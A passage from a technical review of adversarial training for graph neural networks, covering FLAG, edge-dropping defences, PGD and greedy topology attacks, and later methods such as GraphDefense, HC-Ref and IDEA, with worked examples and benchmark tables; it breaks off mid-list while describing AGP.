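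## FLAG: adversarial perturbations as data augmentation

*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed FLAG, short for Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs, as a way to raise clean accuracy. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. FLAG trains only on perturbed node features with the true labels, a return to the min-max objective. Smoothing methods instead add a term to the ordinary loss, and most of them need predictions for both a clean and a perturbed input at every training step.

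Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies that keep their labels. An image classifier can train on flipped photographs, but a list of word indicators has no obvious equivalent of flipping. Most earlier augmentation methods for graphs therefore added or removed edges. FLAG keeps the edges unchanged and uses the gradient to choose small changes to the features. Kong and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting on large graphs, where many test nodes differ from the training nodes. They also wanted a method that could predict links and classify whole graphs, since GraphAT, batch virtual adversarial training and LAT-GCN only classify nodes.

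### One update, step by step

Each update of the weights runs the network $M$ times on the same data:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_1$, with every entry uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The number $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. Run the network on $X+\delta_1$ and compute the loss on the labelled nodes.
3. Backpropagate once, which yields a gradient for the weights and a gradient for the perturbation. Store the weight gradient and leave the weights as they are.
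4. Move every entry of the perturbation by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat the run and the backpropagation with the new perturbation, and add the new weight gradient to the stored one. Continue until the network has made $M$ passes.
6. Update the weights once, using the average of the $M$ gradients.

In symbols, with learning rate $\tau$,

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big).$$

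Kong and colleagues set $M=3$ in all their FLAG experiments and describe this as three ascent steps, but only two of the steps affect the weights. The first pass, which contributes a third of every update, uses only random noise. The second pass uses the perturbation after one ascent step, and the third uses it after two. The pseudocode computes a third step that no pass uses, and the PyTorch code in the appendix leaves it out.

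FLAG also omits the projection that keeps a PGD perturbation within its budget $\varepsilon$. With three passes, no entry can move further than $3\alpha$, so the step size limits the perturbation instead. Kong and colleagues dropped the projection because earlier work had found that large perturbations help generalisation, because removing $\varepsilon$ leaves one fewer setting to tune, and because node features have no agreed threshold below which a change is imperceptible. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset, with values from 0.0001 to 0.02.

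The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a node two links away that barely affects the loss moves as far as the labelled node itself. For node classification, Kong and colleagues went further and allowed a larger step for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. They argued that distant neighbours should have less influence on a prediction, so the model should tolerate larger changes there. They doubled the step for unlabelled nodes in three models on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, and in one model on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. In their other node classification runs, they used equal steps.

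The pseudocode assumes that all neighbours of a labelled node are unlabelled. This is nearly true for ogbn-products, where 8% of nodes have training labels, but not for ogbn-arxiv, where 54% do. Kong and colleagues found that the larger step had a clearer benefit on ogbn-products.

### A worked update

Suppose a labelled node has a single feature with value 1, and its only neighbour, which is unlabelled, has the value 0.5. The model averages the two values and multiplies the average $m$ by a weight $w=1$. The correct label is +1, and the loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-wm})$. The step size is 0.1 for the labelled node and 0.2 for its neighbour, and the starting noise happens to be zero.

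A lower average raises the loss, so each ascent step subtracts 0.1 from the first feature and 0.2 from the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight $w$ is $-m/(1+e^{wm})$.

| Pass | Labelled node | Neighbour | Average | Loss | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.387 | −0.241 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.437 | −0.213 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.493 | −0.175 |

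FLAG averages the last column to get −0.209. With a learning rate of 1, this average raises the weight from 1 to about 1.21. PGD training would use only the last row and raise the weight to 1.175, while ordinary training would use only the first row and raise it to 1.241.

FLAG's update thus lies between those of ordinary training and PGD training. It lowers the average loss along the attack's path (0.439 here), whereas the min-max objective is to lower the loss at the worst point (the highest loss this attack finds is 0.493). FLAG therefore approximates the min-max problem less closely than PGD training with the same perturbations does.

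### PGD and "free" training

PGD training uses $M$ passes to find a perturbation and one more to update the weights. It discards the weight gradients from the first $M$ passes, although backpropagation can produce them with almost no extra computation.

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed using those gradients. Their "free" adversarial training repeats each batch $M$ times in a row and updates both the perturbation and the weights each time. It runs $M$ times fewer epochs (passes over the whole training set), so it takes about as long as ordinary training.

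The drawback of "free" training is that it computes each perturbation with the weights from before the latest update. If $w$ starts at −0.1 for the same two nodes, raising the features now raises the loss, so the attack lifts the average from 0.75 to 0.90. At the same time, with a learning rate of 1, "free" training changes the weight to 0.29. At that weight, the higher average lowers the loss from 0.591 to 0.572, so the second pass trains on an example that is easier than the clean one. A smaller learning rate would make such reversals rarer. FLAG avoids this problem by holding the weights fixed until all the passes are over.

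FLAG also keeps one advantage of "free" training: the model learns from perturbations of several sizes. Kong and colleagues compared FLAG with PGD on ogbn-arxiv, using a GCN and three steps for each method, and found that PGD's perturbations clustered around one size while FLAG's were more spread out. They call this multi-scale augmentation and liken it to the mixture of crops, blurs and colour changes that works well for images.

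### Accuracy on clean graphs

The main experiments used the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large datasets with fixed divisions into training and test data. Besides the GCN and the GAT, Kong and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, GIN and DeeperGCN. GraphSAGE processes a node's own state separately from its neighbours', GIN sums the neighbours' states, and DeeperGCN has many more layers. The table shows some of the results as percentages, where higher is better.

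| Dataset and measure | Model | Ordinary training | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products, accuracy | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| | DeeperGCN | 80.98 | 81.93 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 |
| | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| ogbn-proteins, ROC-AUC | GCN | 72.51 | 71.71 |
| | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 |
| ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 | GCN | 37.07 | 51.41 |
| | GraphSAGE | 53.90 | 63.31 |
| ogbg-molhiv, ROC-AUC | GIN | 75.58 | 76.54 |
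| | GCN with virtual node | 75.99 | 75.45 |
| ogbg-molpcba, average precision | GIN | 22.66 | 23.95 |
| | GIN with virtual node | 27.03 | 28.34 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Hits@20 is the share of true links that score higher than the twentieth-highest-scoring false link. A virtual node is an extra node connected to every other node.

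FLAG raised the score in 30 of the 34 comparisons across node, link and graph prediction tasks. The largest gains came on ogbl-ddi, which tests predictions of interactions between drugs. The GCN gained 14 points there, well above the standard deviations of 5.1 and 3.8 across runs.

The evidence that FLAG helps on molecules is stronger for ogbg-molpcba than for ogbg-molhiv. On ogbg-molhiv, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, FLAG helped four of five models, but every gain was smaller than the standard deviation. On ogbg-molpcba, where the task is to predict the results of 128 biological tests, all five models gained between 0.6 and 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4. Atom features are categories, such as the chemical element, so adding 0.01 to one is meaningless. For tasks on whole graphs, Kong and colleagues therefore perturbed learned vectors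 that represent the categories, which means FLAG perturbs a hidden layer in these tasks.

The losses on ogbn-proteins may come from how the node features were built. The dataset's nodes have no features of their own, so the models build them from the edges. The GCN and GraphSAGE averaged each node's edge features and lost accuracy, while DeeperGCN summed them and gained slightly, from 85.80 to 85.96. When Kong and colleagues gave DeeperGCN the averages instead, even large perturbations left its result unchanged.

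Kong and colleagues took nearly all the scores for ordinary training from the benchmark's public leaderboard, but ran FLAG themselves and tuned its step size for each model. Although they kept the published architectures and training set-ups, the extra tuning could account for some of the smaller gains, such as the 0.06 points for the GAT on ogbn-arxiv.

### Which part of FLAG helps

On three datasets Kong and colleagues compared FLAG with PGD and "free" training, which they ran with eight ascent steps where FLAG had three.

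| Training | GAT, ogbn-products | GraphSAGE, ogbl-ddi | GIN, ogbg-molhiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.45 | 53.90 | 75.58 |
| "Free" | 79.42 | 58.61 | 74.93 |
| PGD | 80.96 | 62.02 | 76.14 |
| FLAG | 81.76 | 63.31 | 76.54 |

The FLAG paper attributes the method's lead to its multi-scale perturbations, and the poor results of "free" training to the lag between its perturbations and its weight updates. FLAG's lead over PGD is convincing only on ogbn-products, where it is 0.8 points and the standard deviations are about 0.4. On ogbl-ddi, the standard deviations are above 6 points. The cause of the lead is also hard to identify because PGD took eight steps and FLAG took three, and eight steps can produce a much larger perturbation. Three-step PGD would have been a closer comparison.

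The comparison also lacks a baseline with random noise of the same size, even though the perturbation in the first of FLAG's three passes is random noise. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of FLAG's gain depends on following the gradient.

FLAG adds to the gains from other regularisers. On ogbn-products, a GAT reached 75.67% accuracy without dropout, 79.45% with dropout, and 81.76% with both dropout and FLAG. FLAG helped less consistently when combined with sampling, which is often needed to train on large graphs because they don't fit in memory. It improved GraphSAGE by 0.66 points with neighbour sampling and by 0.52 points with GraphSAINT, which samples subgraphs. With Cluster-GCN, which splits the graph into clusters, accuracy fell by 0.37 points.

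Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance, which perturbed examples can distort. Earlier work on images avoided this by keeping separate statistics for clean and perturbed data. On ogbn-arxiv, separate statistics added only 0.07 points for the GCN and 0.02 for GraphSAGE.

### The discrete-feature conjecture

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network by about 8 points. Kong and colleagues conjecture that graphs behave differently because their node features are often discrete, like the 0/1 word indicators in Cora. On this view, whether adversarial training helps depends more on the type of data than on the architecture.

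FLAG also helps a multilayer perceptron, which ignores the graph's edges. Its accuracy rose from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv. Adversarial training harms such networks on images, so message passing cannot fully explain why it helps on graphs.

They also point to MNIST, whose handwritten digits consist mostly of pixels close to pure black or white. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on this dataset.

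Their third observation comes from an experiment on Cora. They added Gaussian noise to the word indicators, which made the features continuous, and trained a GCN with and without one-step adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training improved accuracy when there was no noise, but began to reduce accuracy as the noise grew.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to support the conjecture, and the evidence for it is also flawed. Gaussian noise makes the features continuous but also obscures the words they represent, so adversarial training may do harm in that experiment because little signal is left. A better test would make the features continuous without losing information, for example by rotating the feature matrix.

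The benchmark results come close to testing the conjecture, and they don't fit it well. Kong and colleagues describe the features of ogbn-products as binary word indicators, but the Open Graph Benchmark had already used principal component analysis to compress them into 100 continuous numbers per product. *IDEA* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the features of ogbn-arxiv as averages of word embeddings, which are also continuous. FLAG improved every model that Kong and colleagues list for ogbn-arxiv, and some of its clearest gains were on ogbn-products. The largest gains were on ogbl-ddi, where the drugs have no features and the models learn a vector for each one.

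Scarce labels are another possible explanation, since regularisation tends to help more when there is less to learn from. Kong and colleagues mention label scarcity as a reason to try adversarial perturbations. Four models were tested on both ogbn-products, where 8% of nodes are labelled for training, and ogbn-arxiv, where 54% are. Three of them gained 0.7 to 2.3 points more on ogbn-products than on ogbn-arxiv, and GraphSAGE gained about the same on both. The two graphs differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

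### FLAG-trained models under attack

None of these experiments measured accuracy under attack. Marrium and Mahmood (2022) later classified FLAG as an augmentation method that manipulates features in *Data Augmentation for Graph Data*, while Tao and colleagues call it a state-of-the-art adversarial training method and use it as a defence to compare with their own.

They collected some of the evidence that Kong and colleagues did not, by training a GCN with and without FLAG and attacking it at test time in four ways. NETTACK changed existing edges. The other three attacks injected new nodes and connected them to the graph. The injection version of PGD optimises the new nodes' features by gradient steps, TDGIA first searches for weak places to attach the nodes, and G-NIA trains a network to generate the attack. The budget was 20% of the edges for NETTACK and 20% of nodes and edges for the others.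 The table gives percentage accuracy on the targeted nodes.

| Graph | Training | Clean | NETTACK | PGD injection | TDGIA | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ordinary | 85.0 | 83.0 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 2.3 |
| | FLAG | 85.8 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 64.8 |
| Reddit (part) | Ordinary | 84.9 | 84.8 | 46.0 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| | FLAG | 86.9 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Ordinary | 65.3 | – | 41.1 | 33.1 | 4.6 |
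| | FLAG | 61.0 | – | 24.2 | 29.3 | 11.5 |

FLAG greatly improved robustness to injected nodes on Cora and Reddit, with similar results on Citeseer and part of ogbn-products. The gains of 16 to 76 points are far too large to come from better clean accuracy.

Training on perturbed features plausibly helps here because an injected neighbour adds its own features to the target's sum, and in the first layer a suitable change to the target's features would have the same effect. The NETTACK results are less informative because that attack lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by only 2 points on Cora and 0.1 on Reddit.

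On ogbn-arxiv, FLAG reduced clean accuracy by 4 points and did worse than ordinary training under two of the three attacks. Kong and colleagues had found a small gain in clean accuracy for a GCN on the same graph, though with a different data split. The step size or another setting may have been wrong in the experiment where accuracy fell.

Tao and colleagues also poisoned the training graph with Metattack. With 20% of edges changed, FLAG raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.2% on Cora and from 60.1% to 64.1% on Citeseer. On Reddit it lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 63.7%, although it helped when 5% of edges were changed. Training on perturbed features can evidently protect somewhat against changed edges, but not reliably.

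*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) also tests several models with and without FLAG against injection attacks at test time. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each. Half of the ten attacks kept the new nodes similar to their neighbours, which helps them get past defences that cut suspicious edges.

The next table gives average accuracy over the clean graph and the ten attacks for two models with built-in defences. RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions to absorb the effect of an attack, and RGAT is an attention network designed to give less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. Computers is a graph of products, with edges between those that customers bought together.

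| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustGCN | 68.2 | 43.3 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| RobustGCN with FLAG | 74.2 | 55.9 | 74.9 | 63.3 |
| RGAT | 66.5 | 68.5 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| RGAT with FLAG | 72.0 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 61.6 |

FLAG again helped clearly on Cora but hardly at all on ogbn-arxiv. When the attacks on ogbn-arxiv concentrated on 800 target nodes, FLAG raised RobustGCN's average from 41.9% to 42.7% but lowered RGAT's from 42.4% to 37.0%.

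These experiments used 100 steps on Cora, 50 on Citeseer and 10 on the other two graphs, many more than Kong and colleagues used. With a step size of 0.001, a feature could move by about 0.1 on Cora but only 0.01 on ogbn-arxiv. This may partly explain why protection differed between the two graphs, although their features also have different scales. The gains on Cora are evidence for a longer and stronger form of FLAG than the three-step version, which might protect less.

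Longer training attacks do not suit every graph. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* reports that large steps could reduce accuracy on Chameleon and Squirrel, where most edges join nodes of different classes, so its experiments on these graphs used ten steps of 0.0005.

In both studies, the attackers lacked access to the defended model's weights. The 2022 study computed its attacks on a three-layer surrogate GCN, and Tao and colleagues limited the attacker to the model's inputs and outputs. An adaptive attack that uses the FLAG-trained model's gradients could do more damage, so the measured accuracies are probably higher than the worst case. Neither study tested an attacker who changes the features of existing nodes, the threat closest to FLAG's training.

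### Variants and later uses

*CAP* alternates between training steps that perturb the weights and FLAG-style steps that perturb the features. Perturbations in the first epochs can disrupt learning, so CAP begins with ordinary training. PerturbEmbedding, from Yang and colleagues, perturbs hidden layers instead.

IDEA, the defence that Tao and colleagues proposed, uses FLAG's feature perturbations as one ingredient and adds changes to the edges. It then tries to remove traces of the attack from what the model learns:

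1. An encoder turns each node of the perturbed graph into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. A second network sorts the nodes into groups, called attack domains, which training makes as different from one another as possible.
3. One classifier predicts a node's label from its representation alone, and another also receives the node's group.
4. Training penalises the amount by which the second classifier does better. If the group helps to predict the label, the representation still depends on how the attack altered the node.
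5. The same penalty applies when the classifiers predict a node's label from a neighbour's representation.

Under the G-NIA attack, IDEA reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora, compared with 64.8% for FLAG. On ogbn-arxiv it reached 52.9% under PGD injection, compared with 24.2% for FLAG and 41.1% for ordinary training. IDEA also had higher clean accuracy, beating the ordinary GCN by 8 points on Citeseer, so its advantage there is only partly due to resistance to attack. Tao and colleagues proved that IDEA finds features unaffected by the attack, assuming that labels depend linearly on those features and that the training attacks are diverse enough. In their experiments, attackers had the same limited access to IDEA as to FLAG.

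Recent work outside robustness research mostly uses FLAG for data augmentation, as Kong and colleagues intended. *Benchmarking Toxic Molecule Classification using Graph Neural Networks and Few Shot Learning* (2023) applied it to predicting toxicity. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) used it as a baseline for finding promising drug molecules. Its other baselines included GREA, which alters the parts of a molecule that matter least for the prediction, and DCT, which generates altered molecules with a diffusion model. FLAG's short code also makes it a convenient programming exercise. *ResearchCodeAgent* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that turns research methods into code, and gave the agents a description of FLAG to implement.

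## Training against changed edges

Training on perturbed features protects unevenly against changed edges. Changing the edges during training is more direct, but finding the worst change requires searching through combinations of present and absent edges. The earliest method avoided this search by deleting edges at random.

### Random edge dropping

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented several attacks on edges and one defence that takes little compute. At every training step, the defence deletes random edges across the graph, recomputes the affected entries of the normalised adjacency matrix, and updates the model's weights using the thinned graph.

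A GCN was tested against attackers who could delete one edge within two steps of the target node. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Cora, ordinary | Cora, edge dropping | Citeseer, ordinary | Citeseer, edge dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 81.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Random deletion | 78.5 | 79.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Deletion chosen by gradient | 71.3 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 63.9 |
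| Deletion chosen by reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 72.8 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

Edge dropping gained about 1 point against the two stronger attacks, except on Pubmed, where it gained 0.1 points or less. On Cora, much of the gain also appears on the clean graph.

Dai and colleagues called this a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, but it lowers the average loss over random deletions without searching for the worst one. On Cora, a random deletion lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 2.5 points, while the most harmful deletion for each target, found by trying them all, lowered it by 10.3. The gap widens when deletions do harm in combination. Suppose a prediction fails only if two particular edges disappear together. If training drops 10% of edges, both disappear in about 1% of training steps, whereas an attacker with two deletions can choose that pair every time. Edge dropping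 also never adds edges, so it doesn't train the model on false links.

In *HC-Ref*, Pei, Yang and Shen (2023) later tested edge dropping against attackers who could both add and delete edges. On Cora and Citeseer, with 5% to 20% of edges changed, edge dropping beat an undefended GCN in 4 of 16 comparisons and did worse in the other 12.

### The PGD topology attack

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, found a way to search for harmful edge changes by gradient. They give every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 otherwise. Flipping adds an edge where there was none and removes it where there was one:

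$$A' = A + C\circ S.$$

The matrix $S$ holds the variables, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $C_{ij}$ is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. On Cora, with a budget of 5% of the edges, at most 271 of these variables can be 1.

The attack then relaxes the problem by letting each variable take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 on a missing edge creates a link of weight 0.3. The loss now changes smoothly with $s$, so the attacker can follow its gradient:

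$$a = s + \eta\,\nabla_s L(s,W),\qquad s \leftarrow \Pi(a).$$

Here $W$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. After the gradient step, some values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest permitted point. It first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped values fit the budget, it stops there. Otherwise it goes back to $a$, subtracts the same shift $\mu$ from every value, and clips again:

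$$s_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\ a_i-\mu)\big),\qquad \text{with } \mu>0 \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i s_i=\varepsilon.$$

The projection shifts the values of all pairs by the same amount, except those that reach 0 or 1, because it minimises squared distance. If it lowered one value less than another, moving a little budget from the first to the second would bring the result closer to $a$.

Suppose three pairs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the budget is 1. The scores add up to 1.7, which is 0.7 over the budget. Subtracting a third of the excess, 0.233, from each would make the third score negative, so the third becomes 0. The other two add up to 1.5, so subtracting 0.25 from each meets the budget and gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Dividing all three scores by 1.7 would also meet the budget, but it would leave 0.12 on the third pair. Subtraction removes weak candidates entirely, which helps when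 there are millions of pairs.

With so many pairs, the attacker can't tell in advance which ones will reach 0, so Xu and colleagues find the shift by bisection. The total falls as $\mu$ rises, which means that each trial value shows whether to go higher or lower. The search starts between the smallest score minus 1 and the largest score, here −0.8 and 0.9:

| Trial shift | Values after clipping | Total | Next move |
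|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.850, 0.550, 0.150 | 1.550 | Higher |
| 0.475 | 0.425, 0.125, 0 | 0.550 | Lower |
| 0.2625 | 0.6375, 0.3375, 0 | 0.975 | Lower |

Each trial halves the interval, so 11 trials locate the shift to within 0.001.

The final step turns the fractions back into a real graph by treating each one as the probability of flipping its pair. In the example, a random draw flips only the first pair 42% of the time, only the second 12%, neither 23% and both 23%. Flipping both exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues make 20 draws, discard any over budget and keep the most harmful of the rest.

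The sampled graph may do less harm than the relaxed loss indicates. In the three-node graph a–b–c from the introduction, adding the edge a–c lowers node a's score from 0.083 to −0.333. Adding half an edge lowers it to −0.253, about four-fifths of the effect for half the budget. The relaxed search can therefore favour many low-weight edges that no attacker could create.

The PGD attack was still stronger than the alternatives at the time. With 5% of edges changed, it raised a GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack raised it to 25.2%, and DICE, which randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, raised it to 18.9%. This version of PGD maximized cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A second version targeted the margin between the correct class's probability and the highest other one. It did about as well on Cora (27.8%) and slightly better on Citeseer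 (37.1% against 36.0%).

### The training algorithm and its main result

Xu and colleagues then used the attack for the inner maximisation of adversarial training:

1. Hold the weights fixed and take 20 projected gradient steps on $s$ to raise the cross-entropy loss, continuing from the previous round's $s$.
2. Hold $s$ fixed and take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss.
3. Repeat for 1,000 rounds.

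The pseudocode has no sampling step, so, as written, the weights are trained on graphs with fractional edges. Ordinary training needed only 200 rounds. The network also had 32 hidden units instead of the usual 16, because Mądry and colleagues had found in image experiments that robust classifiers need more capacity.

The experiments used 140 labelled nodes on Cora, 120 on Citeseer and 1,000 test nodes on each, with five different splits. Both the training attack and the test attack could change 5% of edges. The table gives error rates as percentages.

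| Graph and training | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph, ordinary training | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| Clean graph, adversarial training | 18.1 | 28.7 |
| Attacked graph, ordinary training | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Attacked graph, adversarial training | 22.0 | 32.2 |

On Cora, the attack added 9.8 points of error after ordinary training and 3.9 after adversarial training. On Citeseer, adversarial training reduced the added error from 7.1 points to 3.5. Unlike in the image experiments, it hardly changed clean error.

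Gosch and colleagues later found that most of the gain came from self-training, in which a second model learns from labels that a first model predicted for the unlabelled nodes, so these numbers are weaker evidence for adversarial training than they appear. The protection also nearly vanishes on Cora when the attacker can change 10% of edges instead of 5%.

### Why the order of min and max matters

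The same paper attacks a GCN whose owner can retrain it after the edges change. This is a poisoning attack, and its formula contains the same two operations in the opposite order:

$$\text{training: } \min_W \max_s L(s,W),\qquad \text{attack on a retrainable model: } \max_s \min_W L(s,W).$$

In adversarial training, the defender commits to weights first and the attacker responds to them. In the poisoning attack, the attacker commits to a graph first and the defender responds by retraining. Moving second is an advantage, as a small example with two possible graphs and two possible sets of weights shows:

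| | Loss on graph 1 | Loss on graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weights B | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the defender goes first, the attacker answers weights A with graph 2 and weights B with graph 1, so the loss is 1.0 either way. If the attacker goes first, the defender picks the matching weights and the loss is 0.2. In general, the training problem's value is at least as high as the poisoning problem's. The two would be equal if the loss were convex in the weights and concave in $s$, but a neural network's loss is not. The worst graph for a model that can be retrained may therefore be the wrong one to train against.

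To solve the poisoning problem, Xu and colleagues alternate between gradient steps on the weights and on $s$. On Cora, the error on the resulting graph was 26.4% with the original weights but 30.8% with the retrained ones. Perfect retraining could only lower the loss on the altered graph, so the higher error is surprising. They suggest that the retrained weights were suboptimal, which would make the attack look stronger than it was.

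### Reaching nodes far from the labels

A two-layer GCN's training loss depends only on edges near labelled nodes, so when labels are few, the inner maximisation over edge changes leaves most distant nodes alone. Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019) noted in *GraphDefense* that a test node may be four steps from the nearest labelled node, in which case it benefits little from adversarial training.

They addressed this by predicting a label for every unlabelled node with an ordinary GCN, then including random groups of those nodes in the attack and the training loss. Their attack also allows edge weights other than 0 or 1, including fractional and negative values, even at the end of the attack. They argue that training examples need not be graphs that a real attacker could build.

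The next table gives accuracy in per cent when an attacker targeted groups of 100 nodes, changing 100 edges on Cora and 70 on Citeseer.

| Training | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 84.5 | 40.8 | 74.3 | 39.6 |
| Edge dropping | 83.4 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 41.0 |
| Training on 0/1 edge changes | 83.0 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 40.4 |
| GraphDefense | 84.9 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 62.8 |

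GraphDefense did far better here, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of continuous edges. As written, the 0/1 method changes a single edge each time it builds a training graph, while GraphDefense can adjust every entry of the matrix at once, so the 0/1 method may have trained against a much weaker attack. When the attacker targeted one node and changed one edge, the 0/1 method did slightly better than GraphDefense on Cora (55.4% against 54.0%) and worse on Citeseer (55.2% against 63.2%). Training on predicted labels is also a form of self-training, so some of GraphDefense's lead over the ordinary GCN may come from the same source as the gains from the 2019 PGD method.

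### Greedy and gradient-free attacks

The PGD attack processes every pair of nodes at every step. Pubmed has about 194 million pairs, and *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists the attack as infeasible on that graph. The paper proposes two replacements that keep every edge value at 0 or 1 throughout the attack.

The greedy topology attack (GTA) computes the gradient for every pair of nodes and reverses its sign for existing edges, so that a high score always means a flip should raise the loss. It flips the $n$ highest-scoring pairs, recomputes the gradient on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. It records its flips so that it doesn't undo them later. A larger $n$ makes the attack faster but weaker, because it makes more flips from each gradient.

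For the missing edge a–c in the three-node graph, the gradient predicts that adding the edge will lower node a's score by 1.17, but it lowers the score by only 0.42. PGD partly corrects this error by recomputing the gradient at intermediate edge values.

The zeroth-order version, ZO-GTA, uses no gradients. It flips $n$ random pairs, runs the model, and keeps the flips only if the loss rises. The method also works when the attacker can't see the model's weights. The table shows a GCN's error rate (%) under each attack.

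| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| ZO-GTA | 24.9 | 33.1 | 18.8 |
| GTA | 25.8 | 35.2 | 19.3 |
| PGD | 28.0 | 36.0 | infeasible |

ZO-GTA came within 1 point of GTA on Cora. Like edge dropping, it changes edges at random, but it tests each batch of changes and keeps only the harmful batches. This selection is enough to turn random changes into an attack.

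Xu and colleagues replaced PGD with GTA for adversarial training and compared the two on Cora. Under the GTA attack, the error was 20.4% after GTA training and 20.8% after PGD training. Under the PGD attack, the error was 22.7% after GTA training, with a spread of 3 points between runs, and 22.0% after PGD training. Clean error was about 18% for both.

So the weaker attack was about as useful for training as the stronger one. Perhaps a rough solution to the inner maximisation is good enough. Or the details of the attack may matter little because much of the benefit comes from elsewhere, as the later finding about self-training suggests. The 2020 paper promotes GTA training for very large graphs, but its training experiments used only Cora.

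### Keeping the clean graph in the loss

The methods of Xu and colleagues train only on perturbed graphs. Pei and colleagues argued that this can leave nodes close to the decision boundary, and that a constantly changing adjacency matrix makes training unstable. Their method, HC-Ref, uses the relaxed PGD attack but adds a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed graphs. It trains in three phases:

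1. Train a GCN and a one-layer classifier on the clean graph.
2. Freeze the classifier and train the GCN on perturbed graphs, penalising differences between its hidden representations of the clean and perturbed graphs.
3. Freeze the GCN and train the classifier on perturbed graphs, penalising differences between its predictions.

Pei and colleagues also used predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the cross-entropy PGD attack.

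| Training | Cora, 5% of edges | Cora, 20% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 75.5 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 52.8 |
| Edge dropping | 76.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 53.9 |
| GraphAT | 78.3 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
| PGD training (2019) | 78.4 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| HC-Ref | 80.3 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The 2019 method clearly helped in this independent test, but at the 5% budget GraphAT, which perturbs only features, did as well on Cora and better on Citeseer. Training on changed edges clearly beat GraphAT only on Cora with 20% of edges changed. HC-Ref improved on the 2019 method in all four columns, by 0.5 to 3.1 points.

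### Edges and features together

An attacker who can change edges and features at once has an extra way to do harm. In one layer of a GCN,

$$(\hat A+\Delta_A)(X+\Delta_X)W=\hat AXW+\Delta_AXW+\hat A\Delta_XW+\Delta_A\Delta_XW.$$

The last term appears only when both the edges and the features change. It represents a new edge that carries altered features to the node at its other end, and training against each kind of change separately would not cover it.

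Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, trained against both at once. They started from a graph network that others had already trained on 2 million molecules, and kept its weights frozen. Their method, AGP, trains only a final classifier and small modules that add a correction, called a prompt, to the node features at each layer. The attack works as follows:

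1. Start with random feature changes between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and with all edge variables at 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for features and edges together.
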